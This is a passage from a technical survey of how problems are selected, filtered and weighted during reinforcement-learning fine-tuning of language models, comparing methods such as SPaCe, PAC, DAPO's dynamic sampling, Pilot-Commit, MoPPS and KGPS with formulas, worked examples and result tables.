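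Wang and colleagues also prove that an upper-confidence rule soon finds the best group and rarely draws from the others. The proof assumes that each group's average payoff stays fixed, which is not true of a model in training. It also measures success against always drawing from the best group, whereas a good curriculum moves from group to group. In their test, always picking the group with the highest score did worse than sampling with a temperature. On logic puzzles with 14 characters, always picking the top group gave a result of −1.38 after 100 steps, compared with −1.16 for sampling.

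### Clusters based on meaning and difficulty

*SPaCe* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) forms the groups automatically. A separate model turns the text of each problem into a vector that represents its meaning. The method shortens the vector, appends a difficulty score from the dataset, and uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the pool into at most ten clusters. It then keeps only ten varied problems from each cluster, so the whole run uses at most 100 problems.

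SPaCe chooses among the clusters by Thompson sampling. It represents its estimate of each cluster's value as a bell curve that narrows as results come in. At every step it draws one random number from each curve and trains on the cluster with the highest number. Uncertain clusters have wide curves, so SPaCe sometimes picks them even if their average is low.

SPaCe sets a cluster's value to the negative of its solve rate, so it favors the problems that the model fails most often. A cluster that the model never solves would get a payoff of zero in SEC, but it gets the highest value in SPaCe. As a safeguard, SPaCe applies a small penalty to clusters whose solve rate has stopped rising.

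SPaCe averages each cluster's solve rate over the entire run, so the rate responds slowly to change. If the model solves 20% of a cluster's problems over the first 100 draws and 60% over the next 50, the recorded rate is only 33%. The averaging also weakens the safeguard, because after n draws, one more result can raise the average by at most 1/n. Eventually no cluster's rate can rise fast enough to avoid the penalty, and once every cluster has the same penalty, it no longer affects which cluster is chosen.

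Do and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on 10,000 DeepScaleR problems and averaged over three runs. Across four maths tests, the model averaged 45.0% before training, 42.7% after ordinary GRPO on the full set, 45.4% with AdaRFT and 49.2% with SPaCe. A version of SPaCe that kept every problem in each cluster averaged 44.6%. Most of the gain therefore depends on reducing the pool to a few dozen varied problems, and the bandit alone did not improve on the untrained model.

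### Rewarding improvement

Absolute advantage doesn't show whether an update helps. *ACTOR-CURATOR* (Gu, Light and colleagues, 2026) returns to rewarding measured improvement, but chooses individual problems instead of groups. The curator, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, reads 2,048 randomly drawn problems and gives each one a weight. The main model trains on 256 of them, sampled according to these weights. Because the curator reads the text, it can also weight problems that training has not yet used.

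The payoff for a problem is an estimate of how much the update raised its pass rate:

payoff = average over rollouts of (new probability / old probability) × (reward − mean reward)

The updated model only has to compute the probabilities of the existing rollouts, which takes much less time than generating new ones. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, and the update makes each correct one 10% more likely and each wrong one 3.3% less likely. The payoff is then (2 × 1.1 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.967 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.025, an estimated rise in pass rate from 25% to 27.5%. The method trains the curator to put more weight on problems with high payoffs. It divides each payoff by the probability of having selected the problem, so that rarely chosen problems still influence the curator.

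The paper's proof that this estimate is unbiased treats the updated model as independent of the rollouts, but the update raises the probability of the rewarded rollouts and lowers that of the others. The payoff therefore has the same bias as prediction gain, and would usually be positive even if the rewards were assigned at random. Fresh rollouts would remove the bias, but generating them would take more compute.

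The payoff for each problem also counts only the change in that problem's own pass rate. Gu and colleagues point out that this would be exact if training on one problem left the pass rates of all others unchanged. But a language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so when one problem teaches a widely useful method, its payoff omits the other problems it helps the model solve.

They compared the method with uniform sampling and with their own runs of SEC, using two models with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the highest accuracy each run reached in 100 steps:

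| Test | Qwen, uniform | Qwen, SEC | Qwen, Actor-Curator | Llama, uniform | Llama, SEC | Llama, Actor-Curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 44.7% | 58.9% | 62.1% | 63.1% | 62.8% | 66.3% |
| Zebra | 35.1% | 36.0% | 37.6% | 44.5% | 46.5% | 47.1% |
| ARC-1D | 26.7% | 27.9% | 36.4% | 27.6% | 26.8% | 35.3% |
| MATH500 | 83.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 52.2% | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

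Actor-Curator beat uniform sampling in nine of the ten comparisons, SEC in only four. The gains of eight to ten percentage points on ARC-1D are the most convincing because they appear with both models. On AIME, the Qwen model solved nine of the 30 problems instead of seven, and the Llama model solved five instead of four. Such small differences are unreliable, especially since each result is the best of about ten measurements in a run.

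The curator increased training time by 9% to 19%, depending on the model and task. Candidate sets of 512 and 2,048 problems worked about equally well, but training became unstable with 8,192.

### Several skills at once

Bandits can also divide training among skills such as maths, programming and logic, but this is a different problem from choosing among difficulty levels. Practice on easy Countdown puzzles usually prepares a model for harder ones, so a bandit can leave the hard level for later. But that practice may do little for programming, and the model may forget skills it doesn't practise enough. The developer also usually wants a model that is good at every skill, rather than one that has improved wherever it could improve fastest.

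Chen and colleagues tested this with nine categories, one for each combination of three kinds of puzzle and three difficulty levels. After 720 steps with SEC, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 42.8% of the harder Countdown puzzles, 31.2% of the Zebra puzzles and 32.7% of the ARC puzzles, compared with 41.8%, 25.4% and 25.1% after training in random order. Accuracy on Countdown collapsed partway through the random run but stayed stable with SEC. However, the single SEC model did worse on every kind of puzzle than models trained in three separate SEC runs, one for each kind. Those runs took 240 steps each, the same total number of steps, and reached 54.2%, 34.5% and 38.1%.

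Absolute advantage is also harder to compare across skills. It indicates the size of an update only if the other factor, the length of ∇log π, is similar for all groups. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) found that when tasks were trained together, squared gradients for arithmetic were up to 33 times larger than for other tasks, although the model's major gains in arithmetic ended early in training. A bandit could give every task an equal share of the problems while one task still dominated the updates.

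Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC*, address part of this problem by adding recent progress to the payoff:

payoff = (1 + progress) × mean |advantage|

To measure progress, PAC fits a straight line to each task's average reward over the last 16 steps and divides the line's slope by the sum of the absolute slopes for all tasks. If three tasks have slopes of 0.06, 0.02 and −0.02, and each has a mean absolute advantage of 0.4, their progress is 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2, and their payoffs are 0.64, 0.48 and 0.32. PAC then uses Thompson sampling to choose a task for each place in the batch. After every step, it increases the uncertainty in its estimates so that old results don't determine its later choices.

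The task whose reward is falling gets the lowest payoff, whereas Matiisen's teacher returned to such tasks. Dividing by the total also makes the payoffs depend only on relative progress, so they would be the same if every slope were a hundred times smaller. Once learning has slowed, the adjustment may therefore mostly reflect noise.

PAC's developers compared it with random sampling, SEC and DUMP in two settings. The first used the nine puzzle categories, with tests on the harder level. The second combined maths, programming and knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the model must work out who is lying. Each score is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation of about 1 to 1.5 percentage points:

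| Setting | Random | SEC | DUMP | PAC | Separate model per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, 3B model | 25.5% | 26.7% | 25.5% | 30.2% | 35.8% |
| Puzzles, 7B model | 33.1% | 34.0% | 33.3% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| Maths, code and logic, 7B model | 43.5% | 47.2% | 48.7% | 51.7% | 56.5% |
| Maths, code and logic, 32B model | 55.6% | 57.8% | 58.9% | 60.0% | 64.1% |

PAC had the best average of the four shared-training methods in every row, but separate models did better. On the puzzles, SEC and DUMP beat random sampling by at most about one point.

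In the third row, all of PAC's advantage over random sampling comes from the logic puzzles, where accuracy rose from 64.0% to 88.8%. Its average on the three maths tests was slightly lower (44.6% against 45.0%), and its programming score was almost the same. PAC drew about 40% of the run's problems from logic. An average can therefore rise substantially even when the balance between skills hasn't improved.

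The evidence that the progress term caused the gain is also weak. Yu and colleagues report that removing it lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 51.7% to 47.2%. But this version's five test scores match SEC's to three decimal places, even though the two methods choose tasks by different rules. Both sets of scores probably come from the same runs, in which case they don't isolate the progress term's effect.

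PAC drew about 60% of its problems from logic between steps 51 and 200, but only about a quarter by the end. The paper credits this shift to the progress term and argues that absolute advantage alone would have kept training on logic. However, its figures show the mean absolute advantage for logic falling from 0.60 to 0.15, well below maths (0.33) and programming (0.30), so a bandit using advantage alone would also have moved away from logic. The progress term mainly increased logic's share early on, when the reward on logic problems was rising fastest.

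A bandit's performance can depend heavily on how many recent training steps it uses. With the smaller model on the puzzles, PAC scored 30.2% when it used the last 16 steps and 29.6% with 32. It scored 23.8% with four steps and 24.0% with 256, both below random sampling. Estimates from four steps are noisy, while those from 256 include results from when the model was much weaker.

Other methods set the mix of tasks by how badly the model does on each one. *Chem-R* (2025), a recipe for training a chemistry model, measures accuracy on each task before reinforcement learning and then draws more problems from the weaker ones. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) updates the task weights during training to raise the score on the worst task. It bases these updates on the tasks' actual rewards because GRPO's loss is not a reliable sign that the model is failing a task completely.

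These rules can conflict with a bandit that follows the learning signal. If a model solves 90%, 50% and 0% of the problems in three tasks, SEC will tend to favour the task at 50%, while a worst-task rule will tend to favour the one at 0%. *Multi-Task GRPO* found that a strict worst-task rule soon gives one task nearly all the weight. If the model never solves that task, most of the training is wasted.

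## What does filtering after generation gain, and what does it cost?

A bandit keeps one estimate for a whole group of problems, so it still draws some that the policy always or never solves. Filtering after generation removes these by checking each problem's rollouts before the update. Models trained this way usually reach a given accuracy in fewer updates. But discarded rollouts take as much compute to generate as useful ones, so a run with fewer updates can still need more rollouts.

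### DAPO's dynamic sampling

Most later papers compare their filters with dynamic sampling, the method from *DAPO*, which discards zero-variance groups and draws more problems until the batch is full. In *DAPO*, a full batch has 512 groups of 16 rollouts each.

If z is the share of groups with zero variance, the average cost is

groups generated per group kept = 1 / (1 − z)

Each batch needs about twice as many rollouts when half the groups have identical rewards, and five times as many when 80% do. The shares of such groups that Koyluoglu measured under uniform sampling imply 2.6 times as many rollouts with four per problem, 1.9 times with eight and 1.6 times with sixteen. This multiple rises during training if the model masters more of the problems in the pool.

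The filter keeps the number of useful groups per update steady, so updates don't become noisier as z rises. It doesn't extract more learning from each rollout, because the discarded groups had zero advantages. If half the groups are useless, 1,024 problems yield about 512 useful groups with or without the filter, so plain GRPO with twice as many problems per step would make nearly the same update. Averaging in the useless groups halves the update's size, but AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, largely cancels a constant change of scale.

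In the DAPO experiments, dynamic sampling was the last of several changes to the recipe, and it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. The paper reports that total training time barely changed. The model needed fewer training steps, and a system that waits for the longest answer before updating can generate extra short answers on processors that would otherwise be idle.

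Other comparisons are less favourable. In *VCRL*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained two models for 500 steps each. DAPO averaged 40.6% on five maths benchmarks with the smaller model and 49.4% with the larger one, slightly below plain GRPO's 41.8% and 50.3%. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling added overhead without improving accuracy, but the filter it describes removes individual correct answers, unlike DAPO's.

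*CuSearch* (2026) reports a gain of 5.9 percentage points on search tasks from dropping zero-variance groups while holding the number of rollouts fixed. Since the advantages in those groups were all zero, dropping them could only change the size of the update or the influence of any penalty terms. The gain may therefore come more from larger updates than from better problems.

### Narrower bands of pass rates

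Bae and colleagues also discard groups with mixed rewards if the observed pass rate is too far from 50%. Their batches have 16 problems with 16 rollouts each, so a band of 30% to 70%, for example, keeps groups with five to eleven correct answers.

To keep the batch size fixed without waiting for whole extra batches, the system generates rollouts for many problems at once, starting with those it has used least. When all 16 rollouts for a problem are finished, the system adds the problem to the batch if its pass rate is inside the band. Once the batch has 16 problems, the system cancels the unfinished rollouts and updates the policy.

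A narrow band rejects many suitable problems by chance. Even if a problem's true pass rate is exactly 50%, a group has only a 55% chance of scoring between 40% and 60%, which requires seven, eight or nine correct answers.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned on 1,107 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, Bae and colleagues also selected or ordered problems before training, keeping those with pass rates between 20% and 80%. They took these pass rates from either a separate 7-billion-parameter model or the fine-tuned model.

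| Training problems | AIME problems solved, out of 30 | Average of five benchmarks | Average without AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 1 | 26.3% | 32.1% |
| Selected in advance, 7B model's scores | 2 | 28.4% | 33.9% |
| Selected in advance, own scores | 3 | 26.3% | 30.4% |
| Ordered in advance, 7B model's scores | 3 | 27.8% | 32.2% |
| Ordered in advance, own scores | 1 | 26.7% | 32.5% |
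| Online, above 0% and below 100% | 1 | 28.1% | 34.4% |
| Online, 10–90% | 4 | 28.4% | 32.2% |
| Online, 20–80% | 3 | 29.8% | 34.8% |
| Online, 30–70% | 2 | 30.1% | 35.9% |
| Online, 40–60% | 2 | 29.9% | 35.7% |
| Online, above 0% only | 0 | 24.9% | 31.2% |
| Online, above 20% only | 0 | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Online, above 40% only | 0 | 23.8% | 29.8% |
| Online, below 100% only | 1 | 24.2% | 29.5% |
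| Online, below 80% only | 0 | 24.8% | 31.0% |
| Online, below 60% only | 1 | 25.8% | 31.4% |

(For the filter that removes only all-correct and all-wrong groups, the paper prints an average of 27.3%, but its five scores average 28.1%.)

The three narrowest symmetric bands did best, and they still beat plain GRPO when AIME is excluded. Without AIME, the 10–90% band was level with plain GRPO. Its ten-point gain on AIME came from solving four problems instead of one. Selecting problems in advance with the 7B model's scores matched or beat the two loosest online filters.

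The results of the one-sided filters are harder to explain. The average fell by 1.4 points when only the all-wrong groups were removed, even though this should leave a larger share of groups with mixed rewards. This is possibly because the model also earned rewards for format and for staying in English, so in plain GRPO it could still learn from a group of wrong answers. Random variation between runs could also produce a difference of this size.

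With Qwen2.5-7B, plain GRPO averaged 39.6%, removing only the all-correct and all-wrong groups gave 39.9%, and keeping only the 30–70% band gave 41.8%. The paper's headline gain of 12 points on AMC, another competition test, is measured from the model before reinforcement learning. The gain over plain GRPO is 4.8 points, from 42.2% to 47.0%. Most of the AMC scores fit a test of 83 problems, not the 40 that the paper states, so 4.8 points is about four more problems solved.

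### Spending less on rejected problems

A training system does not need a full group of rollouts to reject a problem. Zhang and colleagues generate a few rollouts per problem and complete the group only if the first few include both correct and wrong answers. If a is the number of screening rollouts, b the number added later and s the share of problems that pass, then

rollouts per problem kept = a/s + b

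With a = 8 screening rollouts per problem, b = 16 more for each problem that passes, and half the problems passing, each kept problem takes 32 rollouts. Generating all 24 before filtering would take 48 if half still passed. The system screens problems for the next batch while it completes the current one, so the generator runs only once per step. The screening rollouts therefore come from a slightly older policy.

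A short screening round misses more hard problems than a long one. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, all eight rollouts in a round will fail 43% of the time, compared with 8% for a round of 24. But Zhang and colleagues found that four screening rollouts worked better than six or eight, which let in more problems with extreme pass rates.

*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer trial in its method, Pilot-Commit. In one setting, the method generates 16 trial rollouts for each of three times as many problems as the batch needs. It then selects problems with trial pass rates from 12.5% to 75%, up to the batch size, and generates 48 more rollouts for each. This uses 3 × 16 + 48 = 96 rollouts per trained problem, compared with 64 for plain GRPO and 192 for the paper's version of DAPO. The selected range extends further below 50% than above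 it because pass rates on hard problems tend to move towards 50% as the model improves, while those on easy problems move away from it.

Pilot-Commit needed 2.3 to 4.0 times fewer rollouts than DAPO in the six settings where DAPO reached the target accuracy. This is partly because DAPO was run with three full batches generated at every step, even when fewer would have been enough. DAPO also needed more rollouts than plain GRPO in all six settings. Compared with plain GRPO, Pilot-Commit needed 1.5 to 1.9 times fewer rollouts with 64 or 128 rollouts per problem, but only 1.0 to 1.4 times fewer with 16, where the trial uses half of each group.

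The exact limits mattered little in these experiments. Final accuracy was similar with an upper limit of 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% or none. A lower limit of 12.5% did slightly better than no lower limit or one of 37.5%. Pilot-Commit also permanently removes problems that the model solves in every trial rollout, which saved 23% of the rollouts without lowering peak accuracy. In a separate GRPO run, however, about 19% of the problems fully solved in one pass through the pool were no longer fully solved in the next.

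Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, rank problems instead of setting limits. The policy makes eight attempts at each of four times as many problems as the batch needs, and training uses the quarter with the highest p(1 − p). Each step therefore needs a fixed amount of generation, but the batch fills up even when there are too few good candidates. As the model's training accuracy approached 95% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the researchers had to double the number of candidates. If training needs only eight attempts per problem, it reuses those from the ranking, and total generation is about four times the usual amount. If it needs hundreds, the ranking adds only a few per cent.

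VCRL replaces rejected problems with earlier ones from a replay bank, which holds problems that recently had high reward variance. For the first 20 steps it accepts groups with two to fourteen correct answers out of sixteen, and after that only those with five to eleven, which matches the 30–70% band. The bank stores only the problems, so each replacement needs new rollouts, but generation stays within two batches per step as long as the bank has enough problems. VCRL averaged 49.4% and 57.8% with the two models in the comparison above, more than seven points ahead of plain GRPO each time. DAPO's looser filter gained nothing there, so the improvement must come from the narrower band or the replay.

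The remaining approach keeps sampling the same problem instead of replacing it. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) samples answers in rounds until it has enough correct and wrong ones or reaches a limit of 32. It then trains on four of them, two correct and two wrong if possible. If a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, 32 attempts will include a success about 97% of the time, compared with 34% for four attempts. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this version averaged 47.6%, compared with 45.3% for ordinary groups of four, 45.9% for DAPO and 47.3% for GRPO with groups of sixteen. This version generated about as many rollouts as GRPO does with eight to ten per problem.

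The pool suited this method because Xiong and colleagues had already removed problems that the model failed in all 16 preliminary attempts. The number of rollouts rose again late in training, when wrong answers became scarce. Compared with ordinary groups of four rollouts, each step took 2.8 times as long for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.6 times as long for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### How filtering changes the training objective

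When a filter selects problems using the same rollouts as the update, the observed pass rates of the selected problems are biased. Suppose the policy solves a problem 25% of the time and the filter keeps problems with 5 to 11 correct answers out of 16. The filter keeps this problem 37% of the time, when the policy happens to do well, and the average observed pass rate in those cases is 36%. The accuracy near 50% that Bae and Zhang report in filtered batches is therefore partly a result of the selection. Using only fresh rollouts for the update removes the bias, and Pilot-Commit reduces it by adding 48 fresh rollouts to the 16 from the trial.

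The bias also affects the update, but in a limited way. For GRPO without division by the standard deviation, the expected update from a group with k correct answers out of G is

(k/G) · (1 − k/G) · (c − w)

As before, c and w are the average gradients of correct and wrong rollouts. The difference c − w does not depend on k, so a filter based only on k leaves the expected direction of each problem's update unchanged but changes its size. In the example, the groups that pass give updates about 29% larger than the problem's true average.

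The filter also changes how often each problem contributes, and the two effects together determine the problem's weight. Removing only zero-variance groups doesn't change the relative weights, because those groups already had zero weight. Plain GRPO also learns nothing from the groups that DAPO discards, so it has the same bias towards problems of medium difficulty that Xiong and colleagues attribute to DAPO.

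A narrower band does change the weights. With five to eleven correct answers out of sixteen, the expected contribution of each problem, compared with no filter, is:

| True pass rate | Contribution that remains |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 25% or 75% | 48% |
| 10% or 90% | 4% |

Without a filter, this version of GRPO maximizes the average pass rate, so a one-point gain counts the same on every problem. With the band, a one-point gain at a pass rate of 50% counts about 21 times as much as one at 90%. Training therefore puts much less weight on making fairly reliable solutions fully reliable.

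In a related result, Zhang and colleagues prove that their screening method with RLOO maximizes the average of an increasing function of the pass rate, so the best policy still always solves every problem. But a real model rarely reaches that point, and until it does, the function affects which problems the model improves on. *VI-CuRL* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a curriculum based on the model's confidence, where training on part of the pool makes updates less noisy but optimizes for a biased set of problems.

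Rules that depend on more than the number of correct answers can introduce other biases. Cancelling unfinished rollouts, as Bae's system does, favours problems with short answers, although the cancelled problems stay near the front of the queue. Stopping when enough correct answers have arrived, as in some versions of Reinforce-Ada, inflates the measured pass rate. In the extreme case, if sampling stopped at the first correct answer, a problem with a true pass rate of 10% would have an average measured rate of 26%. Sampling several answers per round reduces this error.

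### Savings in steps, rollouts and hours

Whether a filter saves anything depends on what one counts. The experiment by Kim and colleagues with a 14-billion-parameter model and 64 rollouts per problem shows how much the answers can differ. The table gives the cost of reaching an average accuracy of 57%, with steps and hours calculated from their figures for rollouts and time per step:

| | GRPO | DAPO | Pilot-Commit |
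|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per step | 8,192 | 24,576 | 12,288 |
| Seconds per step | 248 | 453 | 299 |
| Steps to target | 500 | 200 | 175 |
| Rollouts to target | 4.10 million | 4.92 million | 2.15 million |
| Hours to target | 34.4 | 25.2 | 14.5 |

DAPO took 60% fewer steps and about a quarter less time than plain GRPO, but it needed 20% more rollouts. It generated three times as many rollouts per step, which took 2.6 times as long. Having fewer steps still saved time overall because the update and other fixed work took up more than half of each GRPO step.

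More generally, let g be the share of an ordinary step spent on generation, m the factor by which filtering multiplies generation time, and r the factor by which it reduces the number of steps. Then

time with filter / time without = (1 − g + g · m) / r

When Foster and colleagues added their ranking to PPO on the MATH problems, the model matched the best accuracy of ordinary PPO in 2.5 times fewer steps. Generation took 20 seconds of a 220-second step in ordinary PPO, and 80 seconds per step with the ranking. The run with the ranking therefore needed 1.6 times as many rollouts but about half the time. If generation had taken 80% of an ordinary step, as it can when answers are long, the same method would have taken 36% longer than ordinary PPO.

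Similarly, Bae and colleagues found that the 40–60% band passed plain GRPO's best validation reward in less than half the steps, the fewest of any band. But it rejected so many groups that its batches took longer to fill, which lengthened the training run.

Zhang and colleagues measured time directly and report that models reached target accuracies 3.3 times as fast on average with screening. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepScaleR, reaching 80% on MATH500 took 11.1 hours with RLOO alone and 2.9 hours with screening added. DAPO took 16.2 hours without screening and 5.7 with it. Without screening, DAPO was slower than RLOO in ten of the twelve comparisons, although the two algorithms differ in more than the filter. These timings are provisional because the issue announced in the paper's September 2025 notice is unresolved.

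## Can useful problems be picked before any answers are generated?

A method can predict which problems will produce mixed rewards and generate rollouts only for those, to avoid wasting rollouts on problems that a filter would reject. The prediction can use the policy's earlier results on the same problem, its results on other problems, or the problem's text.

Prediction also avoids the selection bias of filters that reuse their own rollouts. But *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) points out that the rule for drawing problems still changes the training objective, even if the advantages stay the same.

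### Skipping problems that recently gave no signal

The simplest prediction is that a problem will behave as it did last time. *Act Only When It Pays* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that problems that are uninformative in one pass through the pool tend to stay uninformative for the next few passes. Its method, GRESO, therefore skips a problem with a probability that rises with the problem's current run of zero-variance groups.

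HIVE, a later method from Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Train at the Moving Edge*, contains a rule of this kind with an explicit formula:

score = max(q^z, 0.01)

z is the number of zero-variance groups in a row, and q is a number between 0 and 1. If q is 0.5, the score falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 over three such groups, and one group with mixed rewards restores it to 1. HIVE lowers q when more zero-variance groups get through than the target and raises it when fewer do. It keeps separate values of q for problems the policy always solves and problems it always fails.

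The minimum score of 0.01 gives every problem some chance of being picked again, which matters because a problem's usefulness can change during training. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of the queries went from zero variance to mixed rewards as training progressed. But the rule treats all mixed groups alike, so a problem with one correct rollout out of eight gets the same score as a problem with four.

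### Estimating each problem's pass rate

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, estimate the pass rate itself. Their method, MoPPS, represents what it knows about each problem by a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible pass rates from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape and act as running counts of successes and failures. Every problem starts at Beta(1, 1), which is flat and treats all pass rates as equally likely. After k rollouts with s correct, the new distribution is

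Beta(α + s, β + k − s)

Two correct rollouts out of eight therefore turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(3, 7). This distribution has a mean, α/(α + β), of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so the true pass rate could easily be 20% or 40%.

To fill a batch, MoPPS takes a random set of candidates, draws one value from each candidate's distribution, and keeps the problems whose values are closest to 0.5. This is Thompson sampling applied to single problems. If the batch is a small share of the candidates, a problem's chance of selection is roughly proportional to the height of its curve at 0.5:

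| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Distribution | Mean | Chance of selection, relative to an untried problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 0.04 |
| 1 | Beta(2, 8) | 20% | 0.28 |
| 2 | Beta(3, 7) | 30% | 0.98 |
| 4 | Beta(5, 5) | 50% | 2.5 |

After one visit, MoPPS is much better at avoiding unsuitable problems than at picking out medium ones. It favors medium problems more strongly after repeated visits. MoPPS is about eight times as likely to choose a problem whose success rate stays at 50% over twelve visits as an untried one.

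Old results describe an older policy, so MoPPS can discount them:

new α = λα + (1 − λ)α₀ + s

new β = λβ + (1 − λ)β₀ + k − s

The starting values α₀ and β₀ are both 1, and λ sets how much of the old evidence is kept. Suppose the problem at Beta(3, 7) comes up again and the policy now solves it in six of eight attempts. With λ = 1, which keeps all the old evidence, the result is Beta(9, 9), with a mean of 50%. With λ = 0.5, it is Beta(8, 6), with a mean of 57%. With λ = 0, which discards the old evidence, it is Beta(7, 3), with a mean of 70%. On Countdown, λ = 0.5 worked better than 0 or 1.

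MoPPS applies this discount to a problem only when it selects that problem. If the policy fails a problem eight times early on, the problem's record stays at Beta(1, 9) until MoPPS selects it again, however much the policy improves. That record also makes MoPPS unlikely to select the problem again.

Even so, MoPPS nearly matched the accuracy of dynamic sampling in the experiments, with a quarter as many rollouts. Qu and colleagues trained two reasoning models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.6% on five maths tests with uniform sampling, 51.8% with MoPPS and 52.0% with dynamic sampling. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 59.3%, 62.2% and 62.4%, respectively. Part of the gain over uniform sampling came from avoiding a collapse in performance that occurred when training with that method.

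The paper's theorem about the accuracy of these predictions adds little. If the pass rate moves by at most δ between steps and η allows for the noise in a group of rollouts, then with high probability

new error < λ · (old error + δ) + (1 − λ)/2 + η

When the old error is below 0.5, the right-hand side is larger than it, so the theorem does not show that predictions improve. Guessing 50% for every problem would also keep the error at or below 0.5. The measured rank correlation between predicted and observed pass rates is better evidence, since it rose during training and settled above 0.5.

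### Letting old estimates become uncertain

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Meets Curriculum*, address the problem of records that stay confident for too long. Their method, KGPS, uses a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a quantity that changes between noisy measurements. For each problem it stores an estimate m of the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), and the variance V of that estimate. After every policy update it increases V for all problems, selected or not, and a larger change in the parameters brings a larger increase. New rollouts then move the estimate:

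gain = V / (V + R), where R = 1 / (k · p(1 − p))

new m = m + gain · (observed log-odds − m)

R is the noise in a group of k rollouts, calculated from the predicted pass rate. Take the same problem, with an estimate of 30% followed by six correct rollouts out of eight. If V is 0.5, the gain is 0.46 and the estimate rises to 51%. If the policy has changed more since the last visit and V has grown to 2, the gain is 0.77 and the same rollouts raise the estimate to 66%. (The log-odds of an all-wrong group are minus infinity, so an implementation also has to cap the observed rate. The printed formulas cap only the rate used for R.)

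KGPS selects the problems with the highest expected value of p(1 − p), averaged over the uncertainty in the estimate of p. At the starting variance of 1, this averaging raises the score of a problem with an estimated success rate of 5% from 0.048 to 0.062 and lowers the score of one at 50% from 0.25 to 0.21. Neglected problems that once looked too hard or too easy therefore gradually regain some priority. The paper's claim that uncertainty always raises the score is wrong for problems near 50%.

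Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on MATH with eight rollouts per problem. The table gives averages over six maths tests:

| Model | Uniform | GRESO | MoPPS | KGPS | Dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.1% | 28.9% | 30.0% | 31.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.9% | 49.7% | 50.1% | 51.7% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.1% | 47.5% | 48.2% | 55.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9% | 55.7% | 56.3% | 62.2% | 61.3% |

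Dynamic sampling used between 1.0 and 2.3 million rollouts, while the other methods used 296,000 each. KGPS performed best with all four models, and GRESO did worse than uniform sampling with two of them. The gap is large on the DeepSeek model because, as Zhu and colleagues note, performance on that model degraded during training with the other methods.

KGPS also predicted pass rates more accurately, with an average difference from the observed rates of about 0.15, compared with about 0.40 for MoPPS. With eight rollouts, chance alone produces an average difference of 0.14 for problems with a true pass rate of 50%, so KGPS comes close to the best possible result. The MoPPS figure includes the deliberate randomness of Thompson sampling.

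KGPS begins with a warm-up where the policy attempts every problem in the pool. On MATH's 7,500 training problems, this takes 60,000 rollouts, equal to a fifth of the reported total for a run. Leaving out the warm-up lowered the small model's accuracy on MATH only from 73.8% to 73.4%.

### When most problems never come up again

A record of a problem is useful only if training can return to that problem. The average number of visits is

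visits per problem = problems per step × number of steps / size of the pool

In these experiments it varied enormously:

| Run | Problems in the pool | Average visits per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, Countdown | 2,000 | 15 |
| Qu and colleagues, MATH, 1.5B model | 7,500 | 12 |
| Qu and colleagues, MATH, 7B model | 7,500 | 5 |
| Koyluoglu, DeepScaleR, 250 steps | 37,970 | 0.03 to 0.21 |

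Even at 0.21 visits per problem, random draws would reach only about 19% of the pool, and about 2% of the problems would come up more than once. At least four-fifths of MoPPS's distributions would still be flat at the end of the run, so it would choose problems almost at random. Koyluoglu left per-problem methods out of the comparison for this reason, so the conclusion is based on arithmetic, not on a test of those methods.

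Per-problem histories therefore suit pools of a few thousand problems and runs that pass through them several times. A training run can also revisit chosen problems deliberately. *Prompt replay* (2026) keeps problems with a strong learning signal in a buffer and generates new rollouts for them later. Accuracy rose faster than the baseline's at first, but then levelled off and ended about the same.

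When the pool of problems is large and the training run is short, a method needs estimates that carry over to untried problems. Bandit methods that choose among groups of problems provide them by sharing one estimate across each group.

### Borrowing evidence from other problems

BOTS, the method of Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BOTS*, gives every problem its own estimate but also updates the problems that the policy has not just attempted. It needs the pass rates of a weak and a strong reference model on the whole pool. After each batch, it calculates where the current policy stands between them:

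position = (policy's average − weak average) / (strong average − weak average)

If the policy averages 50% on the batch, the weak model 40% and the strong model 80%, the policy's position is 0.25, a quarter of the way from the weak model to the strong one. For an untried problem that the weak model solves 20% of the time and the strong one 60%, BOTS predicts that the policy will succeed 20% + 0.25 × 40%, or 30%, of the time. BOTS smooths the position over several steps to reduce noise. Using a single position for the whole pool assumes that the policy advances evenly on all kinds of problem.

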